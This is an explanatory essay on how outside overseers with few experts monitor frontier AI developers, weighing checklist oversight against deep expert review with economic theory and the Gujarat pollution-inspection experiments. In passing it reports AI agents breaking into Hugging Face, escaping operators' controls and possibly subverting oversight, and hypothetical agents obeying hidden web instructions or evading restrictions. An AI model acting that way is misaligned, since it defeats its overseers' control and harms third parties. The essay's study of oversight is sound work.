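# How outside overseers with few technical staff monitor AI developers

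## Who oversees AI developers from outside, and the two ways of doing it

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers are organisations that train AI models or build systems on them. Regulators, government evaluators, third-party auditors and funders monitor these developers from outside. Most of the worry concerns the few companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the best capabilities available. The overseers' powers differ a great deal, but nearly all of them are small, and they know far less about the systems than the developers do. An overseer can check every developer against one list, study a few developers closely, or combine the two.

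### What each overseer can demand

A regulator has legal powers over developers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, and its enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers. The office can require technical documentation and summaries of training data. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw a model from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

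EU law is now fairly concrete about what "access to a model" means. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can include source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the machines that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot watch the evaluators at work. The law is vaguer about talking to people: the European Commission's *Article 92*, the part of the Act on evaluations, provides for a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards, but does not mention questioning individual employees.

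Government evaluators test models but often cannot compel developers to hand them over. The American evaluator, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), works with companies that voluntarily agreed to share details. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. These evaluators mainly do pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model before its public release, sometimes with very little time. The British institute received Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025, according to miclchen's chronology in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

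A third-party auditor is an independent organisation that checks a developer's claims or practices under a contract, often for a fee from that same developer. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from partway through training), and can talk to researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying this access is "based on what each evaluation needs". But in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessing team and chooses which employees they meet, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

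Interviews can also come with limits on what an overseer may publish. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so.

Other contracts give evaluators more access. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in October 2026. A year earlier, when METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it worked from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Even that was much more than the public sees. But a developer that grants access voluntarily can also reduce it next time.

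Funders have leverage because they can withhold money. An investor, a charitable foundation or a government department that buys AI services can ask for documents, tests or interviews before it pays, and can require later checks in the agreement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies already show sensitive information to potential acquirers under controlled terms, and they want governments to require audits in their purchasing contracts. Funders' leverage is strongest before they pay, and weaker if the developer can easily get the same money elsewhere.

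### Why a small overseer has to choose

Developers have an advantage over outside overseers partly because they keep information secret. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores companies on questions about openness, with one point or none for each. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a point for naming its web crawler, the program that collects pages from the internet, but none for the question about its largest sources of public training data, where the entry reads "Not disclosed". Brundage and colleagues observe that published test results rarely include the precise test conditions, or enough information for an outsider to tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

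Access to a developer's files is of limited use to overseers who don't have enough people to read them. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside specialists who investigated had privileged access and spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises, but they still didn't have enough time. They told of having so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them.

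A small technical staff severely limits how much an overseer can examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an Apollo project at OpenAI that takes six people four months, or 24 person-months. The project covers only the risk that OpenAI's models might try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. An overseer with six equally skilled experts and thirty developers to watch could complete three studies of this size a year, so it would need ten years to cover every developer. If it divided its experts' time evenly instead, each developer would get 2.4 person-months a year for all risks combined.

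### A working week under each approach

Checklist oversight means checking every developer against the same fixed list of documents, tests or practices. An official with thirty submissions might spend until Wednesday recording whether each developer has published a safety policy, filed a report on its newest model and had that model tested by outsiders. She would then spend the rest of the week writing to the developers with items missing. She needs to be careful and persistent, but she doesn't need to know how to train a model.

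In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed developers and asked whether they had commissioned outside testing before release. In its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a company that answers "no" skips to the next section, while one that answers "yes" is asked to name the testers and the risks they covered, and to answer follow-up questions. OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and three private organisations.

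A standard test is also a checklist, and can be a demanding one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes how the data company Scale AI, working with CAISSI, wrote 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and ran them on roughly 30 frontier models. Experts curated the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Writing the questions took expert knowledge, but running them on another model should cost little. Because every model gets the same questions, their results can be compared.

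Deep engagement is sustained expert study of one developer, with access to its models, staff, records or premises. Suppose the same official now has a desk in one company's building. She reads the record of changes that engineers made during a training run, finds an entry she doesn't understand, and talks to the engineer who made it. She then drops the test she had planned and starts building another. She may have nothing to file at the end of the week. This work requires discretion, meaning the overseer's freedom to choose whom to inspect, what to examine and how to judge it. She also has to know enough to recognize which entries to question.

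She also has to stay independent of people she sees every day and whose cooperation she needs. Deep engagement creates an obvious risk of regulatory capture, in which an overseer drifts towards serving the interests of those it oversees. This is presumably why OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. Overseers who keep their distance from the developer can be captured too. The Associated Press reported that some critics of CAISSI's new informal reporting line to the White House fear officials could mute its findings in deference to the industry. Whoever decides what goes on a checklist can face the same pressure.

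### Forms in between

Few overseers work purely one way, and a common compromise is to make the developer explain more. In a safety case, for example, the developer uses a structured argument and evidence to try to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The overseer's experts then look for the weak step, which should take less time than investigating from nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes similar assessments, in which outsiders try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. Two of the four claims that Apollo is assessing at OpenAI are that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. However, the developer usually frames the argument, which will omit any danger the developer has not thought of. An overseer who cannot follow the reasoning can only confirm that the document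 exists, as in checklist oversight.

An overseer can also have somebody else do the close study. The AI Office can appoint independent experts, and the Commission must then consider any contracts between those experts and AI developers over at least the preceding 12 months. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of this work. Their plan grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how little the auditors have to rely on the developer's word, and includes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. The public overseer would need fewer people who can examine a model, but it would still need some who can tell a good audit from a poor one.

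A checklist can also trigger closer study. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model when the documents it has gathered are insufficient to judge compliance. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. This saves experts' time because they examine a model only when there is some reason to. But if the documents are complete and truthful but don't cover what matters, nobody has a reason to look further unless a warning comes from somewhere else.

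### Two truthful ticks

Developers can produce files like that without being dishonest. Suppose one company, Larkfield, sells an agent that browses the internet, runs code and sends email for its customers, and another, Osmer, sells a chatbot that gives medical advice. An overseer's form has the line "adversarial testing done", which means that people deliberately tried to make the system misbehave. Both companies can truthfully tick the box, because each hired competent testers who spent weeks trying to coax abusive or criminal text out of its model.

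Larkfield's agent poses different risks. It might obey instructions hidden in a web page, or look for a way around a restriction that blocks its task. Osmer's system can't do either, but it can tell a frightened parent that a child's symptoms will pass, or agree to a wrong dose because the user kept insisting. Testing one system for the other's failures would achieve almost nothing. These risks are system-specific, meaning that they depend on how one system is built, tested or used, so a list written in advance may not name them.

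The gap between the two companies also occurs in practice. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and asked them questions as a user would. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to test agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking can pass an agent that made a huge mistake along the way. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that, for many risks, the procedures and controls around a model matter as much as the model itself. For example, the risk can depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

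A better list would solve part of the problem. The form could have one page for agents and another for medical chatbots, and once somebody has understood a danger, a line about it is easy to add. But a list can cover only what its writers already know. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, three American agencies issued ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing. Work on the practices was under way by May, yet they appeared three months after the break-in at Hugging Face. AI systems change quickly enough for such delays to matter. How much they matter, compared with a small team of experts never reaching some developers at all, is an empirical question.

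### Counting oversight and counting harm

A process measure counts oversight activity, such as inspections made or documents filed. An outcome measure tracks the harm or risk that oversight is meant to reduce. The count of thirty complete files is a process measure, and it would be the same whether or not Larkfield's agent was safe. Christoph worries that enforcement in Europe could produce paperwork that satisfies the law but provides little information about safety.

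Data on outcomes are harder to get. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, describes the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. That is a kind of outcome count, but it comes from one side of a lawsuit. Such counts also depend on how hard people look, so better oversight could easily raise the number of recorded incidents for a while. The worst harms are rare or have not happened yet, so most studies of AI use substitutes such as test scores.

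The evidence comparing fixed rules with expert judgement is uneven. Economic and legal theory can identify the conditions under which a fixed rule should work better than an expert's judgement, but someone still has to check whether AI meets them. The best evidence on cause and effect comes from experiments on inspectors and auditors in other fields, where researchers can compare ways of working and sometimes measure the harm that follows. Accident investigations explain in detail how an overseer missed something, but investigators rarely write up the disasters that a checklist prevented, so their reports can't be used to work out how often either approach fails.

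Evidence from AI itself is more direct but less conclusive. Audits of AI rules mostly show whether organisations complied, which is again a measure of process. Evaluators' reports show what close study found at particular developers, but seldom what a less intensive check would have found there. Staffing figures indicate the most an overseer could attempt. Studies of funders, which come largely from outside AI, address whether funding conditions and close contact change what recipients do.

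## What theory says about checklists, judgement and scarce experts

An overseer can decide what counts as safe before it sees a particular system or while examining one. Lawyers call a requirement set in advance a rule, and one whose content is settled case by case a standard. "Run these 40 tests before release" is a rule, and "take reasonable care" is a standard. Checklist oversight relies on rules, while deep engagement usually means applying a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) works out when each is likely to be preferable, largely by comparing their costs, which matter a great deal to an overseer with only a handful of experts.

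### How many similar cases make a rule worthwhile

Rules typically take more effort to create, because somebody has to find the right answer before any case arises. Standards take more effort to apply, because a company has to work out what "reasonable care" means for its product, and an official has to work it out again to judge what the company did. Kaplow treats the complexity of a law as a separate question, since a rule can be one line long and an official can apply a standard crudely or in great detail.

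The trade-off can be put in simple algebra. Let R be the cost of writing a rule and S the cost of writing a standard, and let r and s be the costs of applying each of them to one case. Over n similar cases the rule costs R + nr in total and the standard costs S + ns. The rule is cheaper when

n > (R − S) / (s − r)

Suppose experts need 420 days to write a detailed test protocol (the rule) but only 20 days to write a general duty of safety (the standard). For each developer, officials need 5 days to apply the protocol and 100 days to judge whether the general duty has been met. The rule therefore takes 400 more days to write (R − S) but saves 95 days per developer (s − r), so it takes less time overall when n is above about 4.2. With four developers, the standard takes slightly less time, at 420 expert-days against 440. With five developers, the rule takes 445 days against 520, and with thirty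 it takes 570 against 3,020.

So for thirty similar developers, the rule is clearly better. But n counts only the cases in which the same rule gives the right answer, and system-specific risk makes that number small. For example, a protocol about instructions hidden in web pages is useful for Larkfield's browsing agent but not for Osmer's medical chatbot, though both invented products passed "adversarial testing". If the thirty developers fall into ten groups of three, no group reaches five. Rapid change also shrinks n, because a protocol that is useful for only one generation of models has to justify the effort of writing it within that generation.

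Rules can still suit some of an AI overseer's requirements. Nearly every frontier developer has model weights that a thief could copy, so n could be close to thirty for some basic security requirements, even if it is one or two for the dangers of a particular agent. An overseer would therefore do better to choose between rules and judgement for each requirement than to choose once for all of them.

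The formula also leaves out mistakes. A rule can forbid harmless conduct or permit dangerous conduct, and an overseer that applies it thirty times repeats the mistake each time. But Kaplow points out that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires, which favours rules. The standard would also take 3,020 days of work, far more than a small overseer can manage. If the overseer adopts the standard anyway, it won't have time to enforce it against most developers.

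### What happens to the work nobody measures

The arithmetic above assumes that a developer who follows the rule does no worse at anything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why it might. Their opening example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that standardized tests measure. The opponents argued that a fixed wage would be better.

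In the model, an employer wants a worker to divide his effort between several tasks. She can't see his effort, only imperfect measures of what it produces, so she pays him a fixed sum plus a bonus for each measured result. Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on the case in which an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on any other. The worker then spends each hour on whichever task earns him the larger bonus, so he divides his time between two tasks only if an extra hour earns the same on each.

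The employer would like to equalize the bonuses, but this is expensive when one task is hard to measure. A bonus based on a poor measure makes the worker's pay depend on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. For a single measure, the cost of the risk is ½ρα²σ², where α is the size of the bonus, σ² is the variance of the measurement error and ρ is the worker's aversion to risk. As σ² grows, the best bonus for the poorly measured task falls towards zero. The bonus for the well-measured task must then fall too, or the worker will spend all their hours on that task. In the extreme case, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even though the employer can measure one of the tasks well.

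An AI developer's safety team faces a similar choice. Say it has 100 working days before a release, and would normally split them evenly between standard tests and looking for problems peculiar to its own system. If the overseer starts fining companies for missing items on a checklist of standard tests, the team may well spend 80 days on the checklist and only 20 looking for other problems. The overseer's records would improve while the less familiar risks got worse. Inside the overseer, an inspector whose manager counts closed files can likewise have good reason to avoid the one system that would take her four months to understand.

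How much other safety work a checklist displaces depends on what the developer would have done without it. A fixed wage works only if the teacher will still teach for it. A company in a hurry might do ten days of standard tests and no other safety work, so the checklist would have very little to displace. A developer could also hire more people to handle the checklist. The multitask result is therefore a serious warning for developers whose safety teams are good but overstretched, and it is a much weaker objection to minimum requirements for developers with hardly any safety staff.

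Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, and give strong incentives only in the first. An overseer could have some officials process submissions and judge those officials on speed and accuracy, while its experts do in-depth reviews without being judged on how many they complete. The model also implies that employers should restrict outside activities most tightly where performance is hard to measure, which is a reason to be strict about reviewers taking other work from the developers they study.

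### Regulating technology, performance or management

An overseer also has to decide which stage of a company's activity to regulate. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides that activity into planning, acting and output, and identifies a type of regulation for each. Technology-based regulation specifies which equipment companies must use or which steps they must follow when they act. Performance-based regulation sets the results they must achieve or avoid. Management-based regulation requires them to identify their own hazards and plan how to control them.

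A regulator that prescribes a technology has to know a measure that works at nearly every company, but its inspectors then only have to check that the measure is in place. Performance rules leave the method to the company, so the regulator needs a reliable way to measure the result. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation can be effective when companies differ and their results are relatively hard to monitor. Frontier AI seems to fit this description well, because developers' systems vary and the worst harms are too rare to measure.

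American meat inspection is an example. Government inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, a method known as "poke and sniff" that was poor at detecting bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture made meat and poultry companies adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each company draws a flow chart of its process and lists what could go wrong at every stage. It then chooses the points where it can control each hazard, sets a limit for each point, and decides how often to check and what to do if a check fails. The regulations give examples of hazards and responses but do not require any particular one.

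This puts decisions in the hands of the people who know most about the process, and saves the government from designing a procedure for every factory. But Coglianese and Lazer say that the regulator still has to intervene at several stages of production, and that it is often unclear what good management is. Their 2001 working paper, which has the same main title, describes the approach as shifting discretion from the regulator to the company. The company then makes judgements in which it has a financial interest.

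Food inspectors have a partial defence against this. As well as reviewing a company's plan and records, they can collect and test samples of its meat. A company that ships contaminated food has broken the rules, however good its plan looked. An AI overseer can test a model too, but a good result is weaker evidence, because the model may behave differently with other tools or over a longer task. Without a dependable test of the product, the overseer has to rely more on its own judgement of the developer's plan. If its staff can't judge the plan, they have to use a checklist instead.

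Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help, but that the results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make them the main means of environmental protection, even though that field has better measurements than AI does.

### Starting with principles and moving to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments at first regulate frontier AI mostly through high-level principles, such as a requirement that systems be safe and secure, though they could write some specific rules immediately. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers comply, and governments would urgently build up their regulators' capacity. The requirements would probably become more specific over time.

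Kaplow's economic analysis helps explain why this order could make sense. Early on, nobody knows which cases are similar, and R is high because the experts would largely be guessing. The overseer learns something from each close review that it can use in a later rule. In the example above, if the first few reviews cut the extra time needed to write the protocol from 400 days to 200, the rule becomes worthwhile at three similar developers instead of five. This requires the reviewers to write down what they learned in a form their successors can use.

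The proposal rests on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues list. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are at an early stage. They assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices and can cope with uncertain requirements, but have incentives that conflict with the public interest. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, but are better placed to assess a company's practices than to write detailed rules. They concede that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if people dispute these assumptions.

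The claim that regulators assess better than they write is the one I would question first if I were advising a small overseer.

 

Assessing practices has the advantage that the assessor can examine a real system and real evidence, while a rule-writer has to anticipate systems that don't exist yet. But an overseer can write a rule once, with experts borrowed from universities for a few months, whereas it has to assess practices repeatedly, with people who know enough to challenge the company's specialists.

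The proposal also requires the most judgement from regulators at the start, when they have the fewest people able to exercise it. Schuett and colleagues recognize this, which is why they call so urgently for more capacity. If the money or the recruits don't arrive, developers will have a general duty and regulators will have hardly anyone to enforce it. Flawed but specific rules would probably do more good then.

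### Who does the work in a safety case

Safety cases might ease the shortage by making developers do more of the work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which an internal or external reviewer examines the developer's argument, and a decision-maker such as a regulator uses the result. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. Buhl and colleagues see an advantage in drawing on the developer's expertise and resources, and in letting it choose methods that suit its system.

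Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative safety case in which the developer must show that its system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer argues that the model lacks the capabilities to cause serious harm even if it tried. The evidence includes test reports and consultations with experts about which capabilities would be dangerous. The case allows for a year of expected improvements, after which the developer must prepare a new one. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that such a case would be sound.

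Reviewing that sketch would be hard. No test can directly measure a yearly risk of one in ten million, so the reviewer has to decide whether weaker evidence supports the number. She may find a bad step in the written argument if she has interactional expertise, meaning she knows enough to question specialists and follow their answers. To discover that the testers got too little out of the model, she might have to repeat their tests, which takes contributory expertise, the ability to do the work herself. A danger the developer left out is even harder to spot. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost with its crew in 2006, is a well-known example of a bad case that people accepted.

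Suppose six of thirty safety cases are bad and reviewers approve every good one. If they recognize only a quarter of the bad ones, they will approve 28.5 cases on average, including 4.5 bad ones. About 16 percent of the approved systems would then have bad cases, compared with 20 percent without review. Reviewers who recognize 80 percent of the bad cases would bring the figure below 5 percent. Developers do the same amount of writing either way, and an approval looks the same to the public.

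The presumption that a system is unsafe protects an overseer with weak staff in principle, because the staff can reject any argument they don't understand. But they would struggle to reject thirty companies on those grounds, and would block some safe systems if they did. Buhl and colleagues list review capacity among the unsolved problems. They also report criticism that safety cases give false assurance, and note that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. So safety cases can save an overseer staff time, but its staff still need nearly as much skill.

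### Dividing 1,200 expert-days

An invented example helps show what an overseer can gain by combining approaches. The overseer monitors 30 developers and has six experts who each work 200 days a year (1,200 expert-days in total). The developers have 15 common faults between them, of a kind a checklist can name, and each developer is equally likely to have one. They also have an expected 7.5 system-specific faults, with one at each of five risky developers and 2.5 spread evenly over the other 25.

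Reviewing one developer with the checklist takes 5 days and finds 80 percent of its common faults and 10 percent of its system-specific ones. A deep review takes 100 days and also finds 80 percent of the common faults, but it finds 60 percent of the system-specific ones.

| Plan | Expert-days used | Common faults found | System-specific faults found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checklists for all 30 | 150 | 12 | 0.75 |
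| 12 deep reviews, chosen at random | 1,200 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Checklists for all, plus 10 random deep reviews | 1,150 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Checklists for all, plus 10 deep reviews that include the 5 risky developers | 1,150 | 12 | 3.5 |

In the third plan, for instance, ten random reviews cover a third of the system-specific faults, or 2.5, and find 1.5 of them. The checklist finds 0.5 of the 5 faults at the other developers. The combination beats deep reviews alone on both counts because the checklists take so little time. Checklists alone leave 1,050 days unused, and running the same list again wouldn't find much more.

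Knowing which developers are risky most improves the detection of system-specific faults. With random selection, the overseer would need 22 deep reviews to find 3.5 of these faults, twelve more than under the targeted plan. Knowing the five risky developers therefore saves 1,200 expert-days, equal to the time of the overseer's whole staff. Some evidence suggests that real inspectors have such knowledge. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental regulators were better than random selection at finding the worst polluters.

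The result depends on how many expert-days a deep review takes. Apollo Research's project at OpenAI takes 24 person-months, or about 400 expert-days at the rate used here, and covers one kind of risk. At 400 days each, the overseer could do only three deep reviews a year, which would find 1.2 common faults and 0.45 system-specific ones. Checklists alone would then find more of both. Once a deep review takes more than 240 days, deep reviews alone no longer find more system-specific faults than checklists.

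The comparison also depends on the checklist finding 10 percent of system-specific faults. If it found less than 6 percent, twelve random deep reviews would find more of these faults than the random combination does. But they would still miss most of the common faults, so the choice would depend on how harmful each kind is. Of the two pure approaches in the table, deep reviews prevent more harm only if a system-specific fault is nearly seven times as harmful as a common one. That is quite possible for frontier AI, where one failure could be catastrophic.

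All these figures assume that developers fix what the overseer finds and otherwise behave as before. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. If the checklist drew enough effort away from other safety work to raise system-specific faults by a little over 11 percent, checklists alone would leave more of those faults in place than no oversight would, though they would still remove 12 common ones. Deep reviews might counteract this, since a developer that expects one has a reason to keep looking for problems that aren't on the list.

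### The case against discretion

The gain from 2.0 to 3.5 depends on letting the overseer choose, and people may choose badly or dishonestly. If friendly relations with the five risky developers led the overseer to review ten others, it would find only 1.25 system-specific faults, which is worse than choosing by lottery. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because they are well organized and have the most at stake. He also warns that officials enforce laws selectively. An overseer free to pick its targets could easily pick a company the government dislikes.

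Companies can also capture a checklist, but outsiders can at least read it, whereas they may never hear about a question that a reviewer decided not to ask. Overseers can reduce the problem by rotating reviewers and publishing why they chose each developer for review. But rotation takes up a lot of a small team's time, because each new reviewer has to learn the developer's systems from scratch.

Discretion also produces inconsistency. Two competent reviewers could spend 100 days at similar companies, examine different things, and demand an expensive change from only one company. A second reviewer and written reasons would help, but would require more expert-days. A checklist can also be inconsistent, though less visibly, as when Larkfield and Osmer received identical ticks.

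Developers also complain, with some justification, that they can't obey a requirement if they only learn what it means afterwards. This is Kaplow's point that conduct follows rules more closely. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle the uncertainty, which is plausible for companies with large legal and policy teams but less so for a start-up. Some unpredictability is useful, though, because a developer that knows every question in advance can prepare its model for those questions without making it any safer.

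Dickinson himself would rely mostly on general laws about harm, fraud and contracts, which courts apply case by case, rather than on checklists or expert regulators. He thinks lawmakers lack the knowledge to write detailed rules for a fast-moving technology, and that agencies are too slow to update them. His approach would require no expert-days from the overseer, and it could work tolerably well when a chatbot defames somebody. It is much less convincing for a catastrophe, because courts mostly act after the damage, and no payment could make up for it. Judges also exercise discretion, usually with less technical help than a specialist regulator has.

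A small overseer can limit its discretion without giving it up. It could choose five of its ten deep reviews by judgement and draw the other five by lottery, so that no developer could be sure of avoiding one. The lottery would also test the experts' judgement. In the example, five well-chosen reviews would find 3 system-specific faults a year, while five drawn from the remaining developers would find 0.3. If the reviews drawn by lottery kept finding as many faults as those the experts chose, the overseer would have good reason to stop trusting the experts' choices.

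## Experiments and natural experiments on inspectors, auditors and checklists

An overseer that chooses some of its inspections at random can test whether its own choices work better than random ones. The environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, did roughly this between 2009 and 2011, when it let economists send extra inspectors to randomly chosen factories.

### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

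*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on the effects of inspecting industrial plants more often. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 plants, and before the experiment it inspected the most polluting types about half as often as its rules required. The researchers used a lottery to pick 481 of 960 small and medium-sized plants with high pollution potential for extra inspections (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014, an earlier version of the paper). The board inspected the other plants, the control group, as usual.

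New teams of two, an engineer and a scientist, did the extra inspections. Every morning each team got a random list of plants to visit. Their samples went to the board's usual laboratories, the usual officials decided what to do about the results, and the penalties didn't change. So the economists increased the number of inspections and, at the same time, kept the board from choosing where the added ones went.

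Inspectors visited treatment plants 3.24 times a year on average, compared with 1.4 times for control plants. Citations for breaking pollution limits more than doubled, so the program did very well on the board's process measures. Independent teams, mostly from university engineering departments, then measured emissions in both groups. In the control group, 61 percent of readings were within the legal limit, and the extra inspections raised that share by only 3.6 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven. The fall in average pollution was too small to distinguish from no change, but the estimate is too rough to rule out a worthwhile fall.

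The extra visits mostly missed the most extreme violators. The board saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for plants that exceed a limit at least fivefold. The new teams added nearly 900 visits a year, yet in the first year the board found 35 plants above that level in the group with extra inspections and 33 in the control group. The additional violators were mostly moderately over the limit. They got citations and sometimes threats of closure, but they spent no more on pollution equipment than the control plants.

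When the board chose for itself which plants to inspect, it inspected 44 percent of control plants less than once a year and a few plants nine times. To measure the effect of this selectivity, Duflo and colleagues built a model of a regulator that knows roughly how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where it expects them to cut pollution most. They estimated the model's main quantities from the experiment. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned caused three times more abatement than the same number of random ones.

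The threefold figure depends on the model being a fair description of how the board behaves, because no group of plants received extra inspections of the board's own choosing. The board's information about pollution was also found to be poor, whereas the 2014 version suggested that the board largely knew who the extreme polluters were. Both could be true if the board knew a few dozen notorious plants well and had little idea about the rest. Either way, even a poorly informed regulator seems to have done much better than choosing plants at random, and would have done better still with better monitoring.

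The Gujarat experiment gives an AI overseer good evidence for choosing whom to inspect, but much less evidence about how to inspect them. Inspectors measured standard pollutants against legal limits at each plant they visited, whoever had chosen the plant. The experiment therefore supports the targeted plan in the allocation example, where the overseer knew which five developers were risky, but it doesn't show that open-ended study works better than a fixed list.

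The board's knowledge came from years of files on plants it had visited repeatedly. About a quarter of its inspections before the experiment followed up on an earlier violation or checked a promised repair, and others responded to public complaints. A new AI overseer has no such files, so its first choices of which developers to inspect may be barely better than random. Cheap checks of every developer could be worth doing partly because they would start those files.

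### Who picks and pays the auditor

The same economists ran a second experiment in Gujarat over the same two years, on private auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied an audit scheme that the state's High Court had imposed in 1996. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured a set list of pollutants and filled in a standard form for the board.

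The scheme required audit teams to have relevant degrees, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and made audit firms leave a client after three years. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (then just under $500) for an audit. Doing the work properly at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost an auditor roughly 40,000 rupees. The economists inferred that many auditors weren't taking all the samples.

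The economists changed four things about the audits for about half of 473 plants. A lottery assigned each plant its auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost of the audit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the economists also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

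Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit, and suspiciously many readings were just below it. The reforms cut false passes by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more truthfully under the new terms, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the biggest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

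Auditors in both groups filled in the same fixed list of measurements, but they reported either made-up or fairly good data depending on whom they had to please. This is probably the most useful finding here for anyone designing checklist oversight. AI developers who pay for their own audits create the same temptation for auditors.

The economists introduced the four changes as a package, so it is hard to say which of them produced the effect. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A higher fee does little if a plant can secretly pay the auditor more, and repeat readings do little if a reputation for leniency still wins clients. This is sensible, but they didn't test it. An overseer that adopts only central payment can't count on a result close to the 80 percent.

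The plants also had good reason to fear an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them. An overseer that can't impose penalties might get equally truthful audits and see no change in behaviour. Among plants that got both the audit reform and the extra inspections, the benefits of the two roughly cancelled out. Duflo and colleagues called the size of this effect puzzling and could only guess at the reason. The result is a reason not to assume that two layers of oversight do twice as much as one.

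Repeat readings might be easier in AI than in Gujarat. Factory smoke changes from week to week, but a tester can run the same questions on the same saved version of a model if the developer keeps it and hands over the settings. Repeat readings can't check a reviewer's opinion of a safety case, however, because an opinion isn't a measurement. Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and more volunteers than places, while OpenAI's agreements for outside assessment cover four research organisations, which may not be able to do each other's work.

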